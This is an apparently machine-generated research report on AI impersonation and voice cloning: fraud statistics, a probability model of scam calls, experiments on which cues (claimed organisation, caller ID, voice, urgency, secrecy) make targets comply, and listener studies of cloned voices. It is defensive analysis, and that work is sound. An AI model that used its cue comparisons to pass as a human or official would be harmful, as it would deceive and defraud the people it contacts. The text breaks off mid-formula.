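# Measuring how AI impersonation and persuasion scale with model size

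## What AI impersonation is and how its success is measured

AI impersonation is the use of artificial intelligence to pose as a particular person, a member of an institution, or a human being. It can involve a chatbot that types messages, a program that talks on the phone, or a person speaking through software that copies someone else's voice. Most of the concern is about fraud, such as posing as a relative to ask for money or as an official to ask for an account number. This kind of fraud is older than AI, but language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more of it, can now carry on the conversation without a person writing each line.

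Developers have made these models larger over the years, and larger models have generally been more capable. To find out whether they are also better at impersonation, researchers have to decide how to measure success and what to compare it against.

### Three forms of impersonation

A system passes as human when the person talking to it believes it is a human being, no matter which one. Alan Turing proposed a test along these lines in 1950. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a version by Jannai and colleagues in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model, then guessed which it was. When it was a language model, they guessed right in 60% of games, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

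An impersonator can pass as a member of an institution without using the face or name of anyone the target has heard of. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) describes callers who pose as the authorities, accuse the target of missing jury duty and threaten a fine. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, has a rule that defines this form of impersonation. It forbids anyone to "materially and falsely pose as, directly or by implication," a government body, a business or an officer of either. "Officer" includes ordinary employees and agents, according to the text of the rule on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces US regulations. The rule did not cover posing as a private individual, and the FTC's *Proposed Amendments to Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* sought comment on adding that.

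One form of AI impersonation is passing as a specific person, which is what most people picture when they hear of voice cloning. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs* reports that in November 2026, US prosecutors charged three men who allegedly used AI-generated voices and images of executives and attorneys to draw employees into a "confidential financial transaction".

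Success at posing as a specific person depends heavily on who is judging. In the Personal Imitation Game, a test built by Wellyanto and colleagues, an interrogator chats with a friend and an impostor posing as that friend at the same time, then picks the real one. When a language model with access to one author's old messages played the impostor, the author's friends and colleagues picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, too few to distinguish the result from guessing. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite a separate experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which such systems failed to fool the person's acquaintances but did far better with strangers. An employee who has heard the chief executive on two video calls is probably closer to a stranger than to a friend.

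The forms of impersonation can overlap. Cole (2026) reported in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* that, according to police, scammers had cloned the voice of a particular sheriff. A target might respond because the voice is familiar or only because the caller claims to be the sheriff. A human fraudster using a cloned voice poses only as a specific person, while an AI agent, meaning a language model that pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one, also has to pass as human. If a human does the talking, the size of a language model can hardly matter, because no language model is choosing the words.

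"Deepfake" is a narrower term than "impersonation". According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Act applies the term to images, audio and video. A text message written in the style of somebody's daughter is therefore impersonation but not a deepfake.

### How it differs from persuasion and deception

Persuasion changes what someone thinks or does, and it doesn't require a false identity. For example, a chatbot clearly labeled as AI can shift someone's view on taxes. Researchers usually measure the persuasive effect as the difference in average opinion, in percentage points, between people exposed to the persuader and a control group.

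Unlike persuasion, impersonation can work with hardly any argument. A parent who hears what sounds like their daughter crying for help doesn't need reasons, because they already trust her. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) uses the cloned voice of a relative as its example of a trick that requires no long relationship, only a social identity performed convincingly "for a brief moment". A high score in a persuasion trial is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a model would make a good impostor. Real scams tend to combine the two, since even a convincing fake police officer has to persuade the target to pay.

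Deception is broader than impersonation in one respect and narrower in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* starts with the dictionary definition of deceiving, which is causing someone to believe what is false. The traditional philosophical definition adds that the deceiver does this on purpose and knows or believes that the belief is false. The belief can be about anything, so a car dealer who trades under their real name but hides a past crash from a car's buyer is deceiving the buyer without impersonating anyone.

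Impersonation is an attempt to deceive, and it succeeds only if the target believes it. A caller who falsely claims to be from the tax office has impersonated an official even if nobody is fooled. Experimenters can therefore measure how often targets believe an impersonation. Deceiving someone doesn't require a false statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of wearing a police uniform when one is not a police officer, and faking the number on a telephone's display can deceive in much the same way. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can deceive by accident, and it is unclear what intention would amount to in a language model. Experimenters can mostly set these questions aside because they record what the target believed and did.

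An honest AI assistant is a harder case. Suppose a bank has an AI system phone customers about unusual card payments, and the system begins each call by truthfully saying that it is an AI calling for the bank. This is not impersonation, no matter how human the voice sounds or how readily customers do what it asks.

Now suppose the system introduces itself as "Anna from the bank" and doesn't say it is an AI. The claim about the bank is still true, but the system is passing as human. It does so without ever claiming to be a person, because a human name in a human voice implies one. The FTC wrote the phrase "by implication" for false officials and businesses, but it seems the right standard here too. If the system instead admits to being an AI but no bank has hired it, it is posing as a member of an institution, like the callers with phony "fraud alerts" in *Bank Impersonation Scams*, a warning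 from the FCC, the US communications regulator.

European rules also treat whether a system is an AI and whom it acts for as separate facts. Since 2 August 2026, providers in the EU have had to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. In guidelines on this duty, the European Commission (2026) adds that AI agents must disclose on whose behalf they are acting. For telephone calls, it suggests a spoken statement at the start. A distinctive tone is not enough, nor is the ambiguous word "assistant". The system must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

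A truthful opening does little to help the customer decide whether to believe the call, because a fraudster can say the same words. The European Commission points towards credentials that others can verify, such as attestations in a digital identity wallet.

### The chain of steps in a scam

For a scam call to work, the target has to answer, then accept the caller's claimed identity, then do what the caller asks. The share of all the people contacted who go the whole way is a product of probabilities:

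P(success) = P(answers) × P(accepts | answers) × P(follows | answers and accepts)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(accepts | answers) is the share who believe the caller among those who picked up, not among everyone on the fraudster's list. The compliance rate, the share of targets who do what the impostor asks, also depends on who is counted. It can be tiny as a share of people called and large as a share of people who believed the story, so it is useless unless the denominator is stated.

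In a hypothetical campaign of 100,000 calls, 15% of people (15,000) answer, 60% of those (9,000) believe the caller, and 5% of the believers (450) send money. The compliance rate is then 0.45% of everyone called. The 15% answer rate is realistic enough, since the ABA Banking Journal (2026) cites surveys in which roughly 85% of consumers no longer answer calls from unknown numbers.

Now the fraudster gets a much better voice, and belief rises from 60% to 90%. This would look like a huge advance in a listening test. The number of victims rises from 450 to 675, but as a share of the people called, that is an increase of less than a quarter of a percentage point, to 0.68%.

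| Invented case | Answer | Accept the identity | Follow the request | Victims per 100,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15% | 60% | 5% | 450 |
| Better voice | 15% | 90% | 5% | 675 |
| Better voice, new believers warier | 15% | 90% | 4% | 540 |
| More effective request | 15% | 60% | 10% | 900 |

The increase from 450 to 675 victims is still substantial: 225 more people, or 50%. The gain from improving any step is limited by how far its success rate can still rise. If 90% of people had already believed the caller, a flawless voice could have increased the number of victims by at most a ninth. The request's success rate has far more room to rise, and moving it from 5% to 10% would double the number of victims.

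The "warier" row is included because the steps are not independent. People who are convinced only by the better voice are likely to be more suspicious. If the original believers still pay 5% of the time but the new ones pay only 2% of the time, the average among all believers falls to 4% and more than half of the expected gain disappears. The formula also leaves out people who comply while still doubting who is calling, perhaps out of fear. A full count would add them as a separate term.

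Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, measured something close to the whole chain with human callers. They invented a government agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, and approached 644 older people in the Chicago area, whose average age was almost 86. Each person was sent letters, and emails if their address was known, and an agent tried to phone them twice. Of the 644, 203 (31.5%) answered or rang the number they had been given. The researchers put 106 of those 203 (16.4% of the 644) in a "conversion" group because they went along without scepticism or gave something away. About 12% of the 644 shared personal information, which is roughly the product of the rates at the three stages, 0.315 × 0.52 × 0.73 = 0.12.

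The last two factors, belief and compliance, partly overlap, because anyone who gave the last four digits of a Social Security number counted as a conversion, whatever they thought of the caller. The size of the request also mattered, since close to 5% of the 644 people gave those four digits, while 12% gave personal information of any kind. Of the 17 people who called in themselves, 12 converted, compared with 94 of the 186 who answered the phone. Seventeen is a small group, but the gap is consistent with the general point that who gets through one step affects the odds of success at the next.

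Many experiments measure only part of this chain. A listening test with cloned voices measures whether volunteers who have already agreed to listen accept the voice as real. A persuasion trial mostly measures whether people follow a request. Estimating the number of victims from either one also requires figures for the remaining steps.

### What "larger" means for a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Model size is the number of parameters, which ranges from well under a billion to more than a trillion. During pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text, and the training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to improve that prediction. This process repeats across an enormous amount of text.

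Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations all this takes. For ordinary designs there is a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations. Training it on 2 trillion tokens instead takes ten times as many and will probably make it more capable, although its size is the same. Some researchers therefore rank models by the total operations in pre-training, which they call effective compute, and this ranking can differ from a ranking by parameters.

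The next stage is post-training, in which developers shape how the finished model behaves, for instance by giving it examples of good answers or rewarding some answers over others. This is largely how a model learns to follow instructions, keep a consistent tone, and refuse when asked to pose as a bank clerk. Two models of the same size can behave very differently after post-training. A comparison between a company's small and large models therefore reflects post-training as well as size, and many companies don't publish parameter counts. A cleaner test would use models that have the same training text and post-training and differ only in size.

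Researchers often describe the benefit of size as logarithmic, and some have fitted relations of this kind to persuasion. In symbols:

score = a + b × log₁₀(parameters)

Here *a* sets the starting level and *b* is the gain from each tenfold increase in size. If *b* were 2 percentage points, for example, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters would add 2 points. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion would add the same amount, though it takes 90 billion extra parameters instead of 9 billion. Doubling a model's size would add only about 0.6 points. The score would keep rising with size, but each further 2 points would require a model ten times larger. If the score is itself a percentage, like the share of people who believe a caller, the line must eventually flatten because the score cannot pass 100%.

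### Size of the model and scale of its use

Fraud depends both on a model's size and, separately, on how many people it can contact at once. The number of victims is the number of people contacted multiplied by the compliance rate. A human caller can hold one telephone conversation at a time, while a program can hold as many as its operator has computers and lines for.

The two can even move in opposite directions. The computing needed to produce a word is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use, so a model ten times as large costs about ten times as much to run. If the larger model in the invented example gets 0.675% of people to pay and the smaller one 0.45%, a budget that covers 100,000 calls by the smaller model yields 450 victims. The same budget covers 10,000 calls by the larger model, which yield about 68.

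That comparison assumes that computing power limits the fraudster, but often other things will. Telephone companies block numbers, and people learn about the scam. Some frauds also have very few possible targets. Someone seeking one large transfer from one company has perhaps three or four employees to fool, so a better model could help more than a thousand extra telephone lines.

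## Which cues make people believe an impostor

People in the United States reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, nearly triple the 2020 figure, according to the FTC (2026). Nearly one in three fraud reports involved an impostor. Scammers posing as businesses took almost $1 billion, with bank impostors the costliest, and those posing as government bodies took about $920 million. Reports of government impostors rose by 40%, which the FTC attributes partly to text messages about unpaid road tolls that use the names of real toll programs.

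The FBI's separate complaint centre received 32,424 complaints about government impostors in 2025, up from 17,367 the year before (MeriTalk, 2026). UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives the British banking industry's figures for money that fraudsters tricked customers into transferring. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* lists 3,363 cases of people posing as government officials, more than twice the 2024 number.

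| Source | Who the impostor posed as | Reported losses, 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC (US) | Anyone | $3.5 billion | up nearly 20% |
| FTC (US) | Government | about $920 million | up 17% |
| FBI (US) | Government | $798 million | up 97% |
| UK Finance | Police or bank staff | £55.5 million | down 18% |
| UK Finance | Other organisations | £36.9 million | down 1% |
| UK Finance | Company executives | £5.6 million | down 53% |
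| Singapore Police Force | Government officials | S$242.9 million | up 60.5% |

These numbers are rough. The FTC and the FBI both count US losses to fake officials, yet in the same year one total rose by 17% and the other almost doubled. The two totals can't be added together, because the FBI's centre contributes its complaints to the FTC's database. Trends also change quickly. Singapore's losses to fake officials fell to S$90.8 million in the first half of 2026, 31.7% less than a year earlier, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026).

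Totals like these are a poor measure of the effect of better AI. Fraudsters everywhere got better language models at the same time, but British cases of criminals posing as police or bank staff fell from 29,406 in 2021 to 6,016 in 2025. UK Finance thinks the likely cause is public warnings, including those banks show during a payment. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* reports that the FBI received 22,364 complaints referring to AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. But victims who mention AI may be guessing, and the count misses any who never suspected they were talking to a machine.

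Reported losses are also far below actual losses, mainly because few victims complain. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) cites research finding that only 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Allowing for this, the FTC estimates that fraud of all kinds could have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times what they reported.

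Yu and colleagues point out that some victims are ashamed, some forget, and some never learn that anyone deceived them. Because of this last group, the most convincing impostors are probably the least likely to appear in the figures. The British data include only cases in which somebody lost money, so they lack the count of failed attempts needed to calculate a compliance rate.

### What impostors rely on

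A cue is any feature a target uses to judge who is contacting them, such as the displayed phone number, a voice, an accent, a claimed official position or knowledge of personal details. Fraud researchers also describe tactics, such as urgency and secrecy, that reveal nothing about identity. Roughly, these tactics affect whether the target does what the caller asks after cues have led them to accept the caller's identity.

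Apparent authority is one cue that makes people believe an impostor. Lea, Fischer and Evans (2009), in *The psychology of scams*, a study for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, put it near the top of their findings. In their summary, which Schneier (2009) quotes in *The Psychology of Being Scammed*, they write that people "tend to obey authorities", so scammers imitate official institutions and established businesses. Stajano and Wilson (2011), in *Understanding scam victims*, call much the same thing the principle of social compliance, one of their seven principles along with distraction, herd behaviour, dishonesty, kindness, need and greed, and time.

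Several of the other principles also apply to impostors. The time principle explains why urgency works, since people in a hurry reason less carefully. The herd principle is that people relax when others appear to be taking the same risk. The Singapore Police Force, for example, describes investment chat groups in which some scammers pose as mentors and others as satisfied members. Dishonesty works differently, because a victim who has agreed to something improper can't easily go to the police.

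Emotional arousal is closely tied to urgency. Lea, Fischer and Evans use the term "visceral triggers" for appeals to greed, fear or the wish to be liked, which they think make people less motivated to examine what a message says. The University of Exeter's *Email is an increasingly common method of sending scams* reports that they also found victims often keep their decision to respond private from family and friends. This secrecy keeps the person most likely to object from finding out. The finding alone doesn't show whether scammers bring the secrecy about or whether people with private doubts avoid mentioning them.

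An impostor can seem familiar because the target imagines who it is. In *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults*, a set of interviews in Hong Kong, one man described a caller who kept addressing him as "uncle" and waited for him to supply a name. An impostor can also seem familiar by using a stolen account. Singapore police recorded 391 cases in the first half of 2026 in which scammers took over someone's WhatsApp account and wrote to that person's contacts. Because the messages came from a friend's real account, the scammers needed very little skill at imitation.

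Gradual commitment means starting with something small. Monica Whitty's 2013 model of romance fraud divides the process into stages. A person hoping for a partner finds an apparently ideal profile, the fraudster builds trust, and requests for money come only later and tend to grow. Building this trust takes days or weeks of contact. British payment records fit the pattern. Romance fraud victims made an average of 9.7 payments per case, compared with about 3.2 for victims of fake police and bank staff and about 1.3 for victims of fake executives.

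The payment records don't show that the early payments caused the later ones, because someone who trusts a fraudster completely would also pay many times, even without a gentle start.

Most of this research has the same problem. Whitty worked from interviews with victims, and Stajano and Wilson analysed dozens of scams, many of which Wilson had recreated for the BBC television programme *The Real Hustle*. These are good ways to find out what hustlers do, but they don't compare a scam with the same scam minus one element. If nearly every scam is urgent, successful scams will be urgent too, whether or not urgency helps.

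Lea, Fischer and Evans drew on a wider range of evidence. Mind Hacks' *The psychology of being scammed* (2009) lists in-depth interviews with victims, an examination of scam material, two questionnaire studies and a behavioural experiment. Much of the evidence for the individual tactics still comes from victims' memories. Victims who know they were scammed tend to see warning signs they missed at the time, and they can't report a cue that influenced them without their noticing. Interviews also leave out victims who still believe the impostor.

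### Belief as the default

In 2014, the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out truth-default theory, which offers a reason why people believe impostors. Levine argues that listeners believe what they hear unless something triggers suspicion, because the possibility of a lie mostly doesn't occur to them. A trigger might be an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself or what the listener knows, or a warning from somebody else.

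This default is sensible when most messages are honest. Suppose a listener believes 80% of true statements and 80% of false ones. The listener is right half the time if truths and lies are equally common, but 79% of the time if 99 statements in 100 are true (0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.794). In both cases, the listener misses four lies in five.

Support for the theory comes largely from laboratory experiments in which people judge statements that the researchers know to be true or false. These experiments are better controlled than interviews. However, asking people to pick out liars puts them on guard, which is unusual according to the theory, and they don't risk their savings by answering wrongly.

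If Levine is right, an impostor needs to avoid suspicion more than to provide proof. A better voice would then help a great deal if the old one had made people suspicious, but hardly at all if their doubts came from the story.

### Ten versions of a phone scam

To find out which cues matter, researchers have to change one and keep the rest the same. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) did this with real calls to people who didn't know they were in a study. Over one working week in March 2017, an automatic dialler called the work phones of 3,000 staff and faculty at Arizona State University. The researchers randomly assigned 300 numbers to each of ten versions of a vishing call (phishing by telephone or voice message).

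A recording claimed to come from either the IRS, the US tax agency, or a university payroll office, and told the listener to press 1. Those who did were asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number. The system recorded whether they pressed a key but not which one, and a debriefing followed immediately. The payroll office was fictional, and was called "W-2 Administration" after a US tax form, because the university's human resources department had objected to the use of its name.

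Testing every combination of attributes would have required 384 groups, so Tu and colleagues varied a standard call instead. That call came from a Washington, DC number and used a synthetic male voice with an American accent to threaten a tax lawsuit on behalf of the IRS.

| Version (300 people each) | Pressed 1 | Entered digits | "Possibly tricked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IRS call | 12 | 6 | 2 (0.67%) |
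| IRS, toll-free number | 19 | 15 | 12 (4.00%) |
| IRS, local number | 13 | 8 | 6 (2.00%) |
| IRS, female voice | 23 | 13 | 10 (3.33%) |
| IRS, unclaimed refund instead of lawsuit | 9 | 2 | 1 (0.33%) |
| IRS, recorded human voice | 9 | 8 | 6 (2.00%) |
| IRS, recorded human voice, Indian accent | 13 | 9 | 3 (1.00%) |
| Payroll office, local number, pay withheld | 53 | 30 | 21 (7.00%) |
| Same, with the office's name on the display | 60 | 35 | 31 (10.33%) |
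| Payroll office, local number, bonus | 45 | 22 | 18 (6.00%) |

The last column leaves out people who entered digits but afterwards told the survey that the scam hadn't convinced them. Some of them said they had typed false numbers. (The entry of 3 for the Indian accent should probably be 4, which is what the paper's raw counts give and what its overall total of 111 requires.)

Across all ten versions, 148 of the 3,000 people (4.9%) entered digits. Most calls reached voicemail, so the rate among people who heard the message live must have been much higher. Of the 256 people who pressed 1, 58% entered digits.

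The claimed organisation made the largest difference. Excluding the version that displayed a caller's name, calls claiming to be from the payroll office possibly tricked 39 of 600 people, and comparable IRS calls possibly tricked 3 of 600. Calls from the toll-free number possibly tricked 12 people and calls from the Washington number 2, which was the only other statistically significant difference after Tu and colleagues corrected for making seven comparisons.

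The paper's abstract gives a different answer, naming spoofed caller ID as the key factor with a significant effect. Readers could easily take that to be the study's main finding, but the direct test doesn't support it. The payroll call possibly tricked 31 people with a name on the display and 21 without one (p = 0.147). A gap at least this large would occur about 15% of the time even if the name made no difference. Later in the paper, Tu and colleagues write that they can't conclude that the name had an effect. Perhaps the abstract refers to the toll-free number, since an area code is also part of caller ID.

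The university's telephone office added the invented name to its own directory to imitate how a spoofed contact would look, without anyone spoofing a known number.

The choice of measure matters here too. If we count everyone who entered digits, the group that saw the caller name leads by five people (35 against 30) instead of ten. The rest of the original gap came from the survey, where nine people in the group without the name said they were unconvinced, compared with four in the group with it. The toll-free result also weakens, to 15 against 6, with a p-value of about 0.046 before any correction for multiple tests. The payroll office's advantage remains large on either measure.

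The payroll calls came from local numbers, while the IRS calls in the main comparison came from Washington. A fairer comparison uses only calls from local numbers, where the IRS call possibly tricked 6 people and the payroll call possibly tricked 21. Only the organisation and its story differ between these two calls, and a gap this large would be very unlikely by chance (p is about 0.003). The experiment can't separate the effect of the organisation from that of the story, because the story changed with the organisation, from a tax lawsuit for the IRS to withheld pay for the employer.

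The organisation the caller claimed to represent seems to have mattered most at the start of the call. Of the 2,100 people in the IRS groups, 98 (4.7%) pressed 1, compared with 158 of the 900 (17.6%) in the payroll groups. After pressing 1, 62% of the IRS listeners and 55% of the payroll listeners entered digits. The few who stayed on the line for the IRS were probably unusually trusting, so these similar rates don't prove that the two stories were equally convincing after that point. But they suggest that a plausible organisation helps the caller mainly by getting people to stay on the line.

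The results for fear and reward were about the same, at 23 and 19 of 600. All the recordings were urgent, including the ones about a refund or a bonus, so this was not a test of urgency.

### Why the voice result settles little

With the IRS story, the recorded human voice possibly tricked 6 of 300 people and the synthetic voice 2 of 300. The p-value was 0.155, so Tu and colleagues could not conclude that a human voice works better. The experiment was too small to determine whether the voice matters.

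An experiment's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. The two rates here were 2% and 0.67%, a gap of 1.33 percentage points. The typical random error in that gap is

√[(0.02 × 0.98 + 0.0067 × 0.9933) / 300] ≈ 0.0094, or 0.94 points.

To be significant at the usual 5% level, a gap must be at least 1.96 times that error, or about 1.8 points. If the true gap were 1.33 points, the observed gap would exceed 1.8 only about 30% of the time. So even if human voices tripled the success rate, this experiment would probably have missed it. Having the standard 80% chance of detecting a gap that size would require roughly 1,150 people per version instead of 300.

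The data are compatible with anything from a human voice doing 0.5 points worse to one doing 3.2 points better. The caller-name comparison also had about 30% power to detect the gap it found, so there is no good evidence for or against an effect of either cue.

The synthetic voice was also text-to-speech from 2017, made to sound like the robotic recordings in real scams. It didn't imitate anyone the listener knew and couldn't answer questions, so even a much larger version of this experiment would reveal little about cloned voices or AI agents that hold a conversation.

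The comments people recorded after the debriefing fit truth-default theory fairly well. People who didn't believe the IRS call usually said that the IRS doesn't make calls like that, which they could have learned from the many public warnings. Two people mentioned the Indian accent. Of those who believed the payroll calls, four wanted the pay or the bonus, while others said that the call sounded legitimate, that they trusted their work phone, or that the caller asked for only four digits.

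Three of the believers said the call had come from a university number, although none of the calls had. They said this minutes after the call, which gives reason to doubt what victims recall months later.

The sample was university employees at their desks. The journalism school warned its staff by email on the first day, the telephone office blocked some calls for a while, and the ethics board paused the study for about 12 hours after complaints. Because the dialler mixed the ten versions in random order, these events probably affected the overall rates more than the differences between versions.

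Tu and colleagues recommend authenticating caller ID, and Singapore is trying something similar. According to the Singapore Police Force, the government plans a single recognisable prefix for official calls, and large banks now notify customers through their apps when they phone them. These measures give people a cue that is harder to fake than a voice. How much they reduce fraud will depend on whether people are suspicious when the cue is missing.

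### Live callers and older adults

Unlike a recording, a person can reassure a doubtful listener. Yu and colleagues invented a US Retirement Protection Task Force for their experiment, in which a live agent spoke to older people about suspicious activity on their accounts. The result depends heavily on which people are counted.

| Outcome | People | Share of all 644 | Share of the 203 reached |
|---|---|---|---|
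| Never answered or called in | 441 | 68.5% | not applicable |
| Spoke to the agent but was sceptical | 97 | 15.1% | 48% |
| Went along or gave information | 106 | 16.4% | 52% |

Only 203 of the 644 people heard the agent's story, and 106 of them (about 52%) went along with it. The 16.4% figure is lower because it also counts the people who never heard the story and so had no chance to resist it.

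The 52% is the better measure of how believable the caller was, though the 16.4% would matter more to a fraudster with a list of phone numbers. Comparing the 16.4% with a rate from an experiment in which every volunteer listens would make the live callers look much less convincing than they were.

We also can't assume that 52% of the other 441 would have gone along if they had answered. The rate for the whole group would have stayed at 16.4% if they had all resisted and risen to 85% if they had all complied. Failing to answer wasn't a sign of good judgement either, since about 14% of the people who never engaged had dementia, the same share as among those who went along, compared with 4% of the sceptics.

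"Went along" is a broad category, since it includes people who only confirmed that they hadn't changed their account details. But Yu and colleagues expect real scams to do better, noting that the agency didn't exist and that their agent didn't use the high-pressure tactics of real fraudsters.

People who went along scored lower than the sceptics on scam awareness and financial literacy, as one would expect if knowing about scams makes people suspicious more easily. The comparison is observational, however, so it can't establish that awareness caused the suspicion. When the researchers excluded people with dementia, the gap in financial literacy was no longer statistically significant, but those who went along still had the lowest scores on scam awareness.

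Everyone in this experiment received the same combination of letters, an official-sounding name, a live voice and a story about retirement benefits, so the results can't show which cue made people believe the impostor. The live agent and the recordings at Arizona State both asked for the last four digits of a Social Security number, and both got them from about 5% of everyone they tried to reach. That match is probably a coincidence, because the two groups differed in age, in the story they heard and in how many times the researchers tried to contact them.

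### The cues compared

The table below ranks the cues and tactics by how good the evidence is that they cause people to comply. The counts come from Tu and colleagues' "possibly tricked" measure. None of the studies above tested the last five rows in a randomised comparison, so their order means little. A cue or tactic with a low rank may still have a strong effect. Personal details in particular may well be powerful. UK Finance reports that criminals who pose as banks often research their victims using data breaches and earlier scams.

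The last column shows what an AI model can provide by itself. A language model can pose as someone from a payroll office, and a speech system can produce almost any voice, but neither can make a trusted number appear as the caller ID without access to the telephone network. None of these experiments paired a cloned familiar voice with a trusted caller ID, a combination that might be more convincing than either cue alone.

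The first row is the most interesting for the question of model size. Even a very small model can claim to represent an organisation, but a larger one might keep its story more consistent when the target asks questions, which would avoid one of Levine's triggers for suspicion. Neither experiment tested this, because targets couldn't question the recordings and Yu and colleagues' agent was human.

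| Cue or tactic | Evidence that it causes compliance | Can an AI model supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed organisation with a matching story | Strongest: 39 vs 3 of 600, and large on either measure | Yes, though knowing where the target works takes outside data |
| Toll-free rather than Washington number | Moderate: 12 vs 2 of 300, but fragile | No, depends on the telephone network |
| Female rather than male voice | Suggestive: 10 vs 2 of 300, not significant after correction | Yes, with a speech system |
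| Name on the phone's display | Inconclusive: 31 vs 21 of 300 | No, depends on the telephone network |
| Human rather than synthetic voice | Inconclusive: 6 vs 2 of 300 | Yes, if the speech system is realistic |
| American rather than Indian accent | Inconclusive: 6 vs 3 of 300 | Yes, with a speech system |
| Fear rather than reward | No clear difference: 23 vs 19 of 600 | Yes |
| Urgency and emotional arousal | Interviews and scam material | Yes |
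| Gradual commitment | Interviews and payment records | Yes, over a long exchange |
| Familiarity | Interviews and police reports | Partly: a clone needs a recording, and a friend's account has to be stolen |
| Secrecy | Interviews with victims | Yes, by asking for it |
| Knowledge of personal details | Industry accounts of how criminals work | Only if someone supplies the data, which is often stolen |

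## Whether listeners can tell a cloned voice from a real one

A cloned voice imitates a specific person, unlike the synthetic voice in Tu and colleagues' phone calls. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes the usual design. A speech model first learns how text turns into sound from recordings of many people. To copy a new person's voice, the system uses an encoder to reduce a short sample of their speech to a list of numbers that describes the voice. The speech model uses those numbers and the new text to predict the sound, and a component called a vocoder turns the prediction into audio. Some systems need only a few seconds of speech, because the model has already learned how people talk in general and the sample only has to supply what is different about this person.

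Sun and colleagues point out that models trained to minimise their average error tend to drift towards the average speaker, so the result sounds human but loses some of what makes a voice individual. Researchers can therefore ask listeners whether a clip sounds human or whether it sounds like a particular person, and a clone could do well on one question and badly on the other.

### Does it sound like the same person?

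*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025) tested listeners on both questions. The researchers used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 American speakers, using each speaker's answers to two recording prompts. To test identity, they played 304 people pairs of clips with different words and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. They did not tell these listeners that some of the voices were artificial.

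Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, asked much the same thing about 100 American public figures, with 1,290 listeners and a newer cloning system.

| Compared with a real recording of the speaker | "Same person", Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | "Same person", Tang and Groh (all answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Another real recording of the speaker | 100% | 69% |
| A clone of the speaker | 83% | 59% |
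| A real recording of someone else | 11% | 26% |
| A clone of someone else | 4% | 27% |

The newer clones may not be as much worse as their results suggest, because Tang and Groh's listeners also rejected 31% of the genuine pairs. The real recordings came from separate interviews and podcasts, and people sound different from one occasion to the next. When both clips came from a single recording, 91% of answers were "same".

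A fairer measure is where a clone's score falls between the score for a different person (0%) and the score for the real person (100%). By that measure, Tang and Groh's clones scored 77%, (59 − 26) / (69 − 26), and Barrington and colleagues' scored 81%. I wouldn't draw any conclusion from so small a difference, especially as one set of figures uses medians.

Most of these listeners didn't know the speaker. In 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener couldn't pick the speaker's name from a list of four. The speaker's family would probably be harder to fool, as acquaintances were in the Individual Turing Test.

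### Does it sound human?

Barrington and colleagues played a separate group of 300 people one clip at a time and asked whether each voice was real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones. The clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners did better on longer ones.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested clones that were even harder to tell from real voices. They made 40 clones, each from about four minutes of a person's speech, and played one sentence from each to 50 British listeners, mixed with 40 real recordings. Listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment with 50 new listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%.

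A cloned voice is "hyperrealistic" if listeners find it more real than real voices, just as people in some studies judge AI-generated faces to be human more often than photographs of real people. These clones sounded only as real as the real voices. Some individual clones were rated more real than the people they copied, but each was judged on just one short sentence.

Generic AI voices, which the researchers designed without copying anyone, were much less convincing. Listeners judged 41% of them to be human, compared with 81% of the real voices in the same test.

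Lavan and colleagues' clones may have done so well because of how the researchers prepared the clips. They removed breaths and background noise from every recording, real or artificial, and regenerated clones with obvious faults. Testing clones at their best is reasonable, since a fraudster could also discard the bad ones, but removing breaths and noise probably made the real people sound less real. In Barrington and colleagues' test, the only clips that everyone classified correctly were six real recordings with mouth clicks, "um"s and background noise.

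### Sensitivity and response bias

These percentages mix up two things. A listener who answers "fake" every time catches all the fakes and gets all the real recordings wrong, which nobody would call good hearing. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity (d′), how well a listener tells real from fake, from response bias, the tendency to favour one answer whatever the clip. Both come from the same two numbers:

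d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

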